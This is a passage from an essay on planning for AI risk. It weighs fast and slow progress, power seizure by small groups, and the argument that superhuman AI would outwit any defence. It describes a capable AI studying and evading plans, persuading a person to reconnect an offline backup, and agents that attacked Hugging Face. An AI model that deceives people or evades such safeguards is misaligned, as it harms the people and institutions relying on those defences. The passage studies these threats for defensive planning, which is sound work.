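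William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect much faster change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they consider what would happen if AI research systems produced a century of technological progress in a decade. Governments wouldn't speed up to match, so a law that took five years to pass would arrive after the equivalent of fifty years of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start designing institutions before the acceleration begins, especially to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. They accept that advanced AI could help with many of the problems, but think some decisions will come before it can help and others will be hard to reverse.

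The two pairs disagree mainly about speed, but a planner can act without settling the question. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) considers both views and concludes that society needs to build resilience either way, much as it built cybersecurity after the internet arrived. Backups and disease detection are useful at either speed. But the speed of progress does affect what to do first. If progress is slow, a government can wait to see which harms occur and spend its money on those. If it is fast, the government should begin with whatever takes longest, such as new legal powers, because there won't be time later.

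Other critics think none of this would help against AI systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare facing such a system to playing chess against the best computer program, where a person can't predict the program's moves but can be sure of losing. They propose stopping anyone from building such a system.

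Their argument exposes a weakness in robust planning. Unlike a drought, an intelligent opponent would study the plan and look for a gap in it. In the table of three measures, an opponent who saw the government buy the vaccine would attack the hospital networks instead. The emergency package works well against such an opponent, because it prevents at least £20 billion of damage in any of the three disasters. But that protects the government only if the opponent is limited to those three disasters, and a far more capable system could presumably think of another.

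Some defences depend more on physical limits than on outwitting an attacker. An AI system can't erase an offline backup over the internet, however clever it is, though it might persuade someone to connect the backup or do something that makes it irrelevant. Such defences should be useful against criminals with AI tools, and probably against systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which made mistakes and misunderstood their own test. Nobody has evidence that they would work against a system better than people at everything, and nobody could safely run an experiment to find out.
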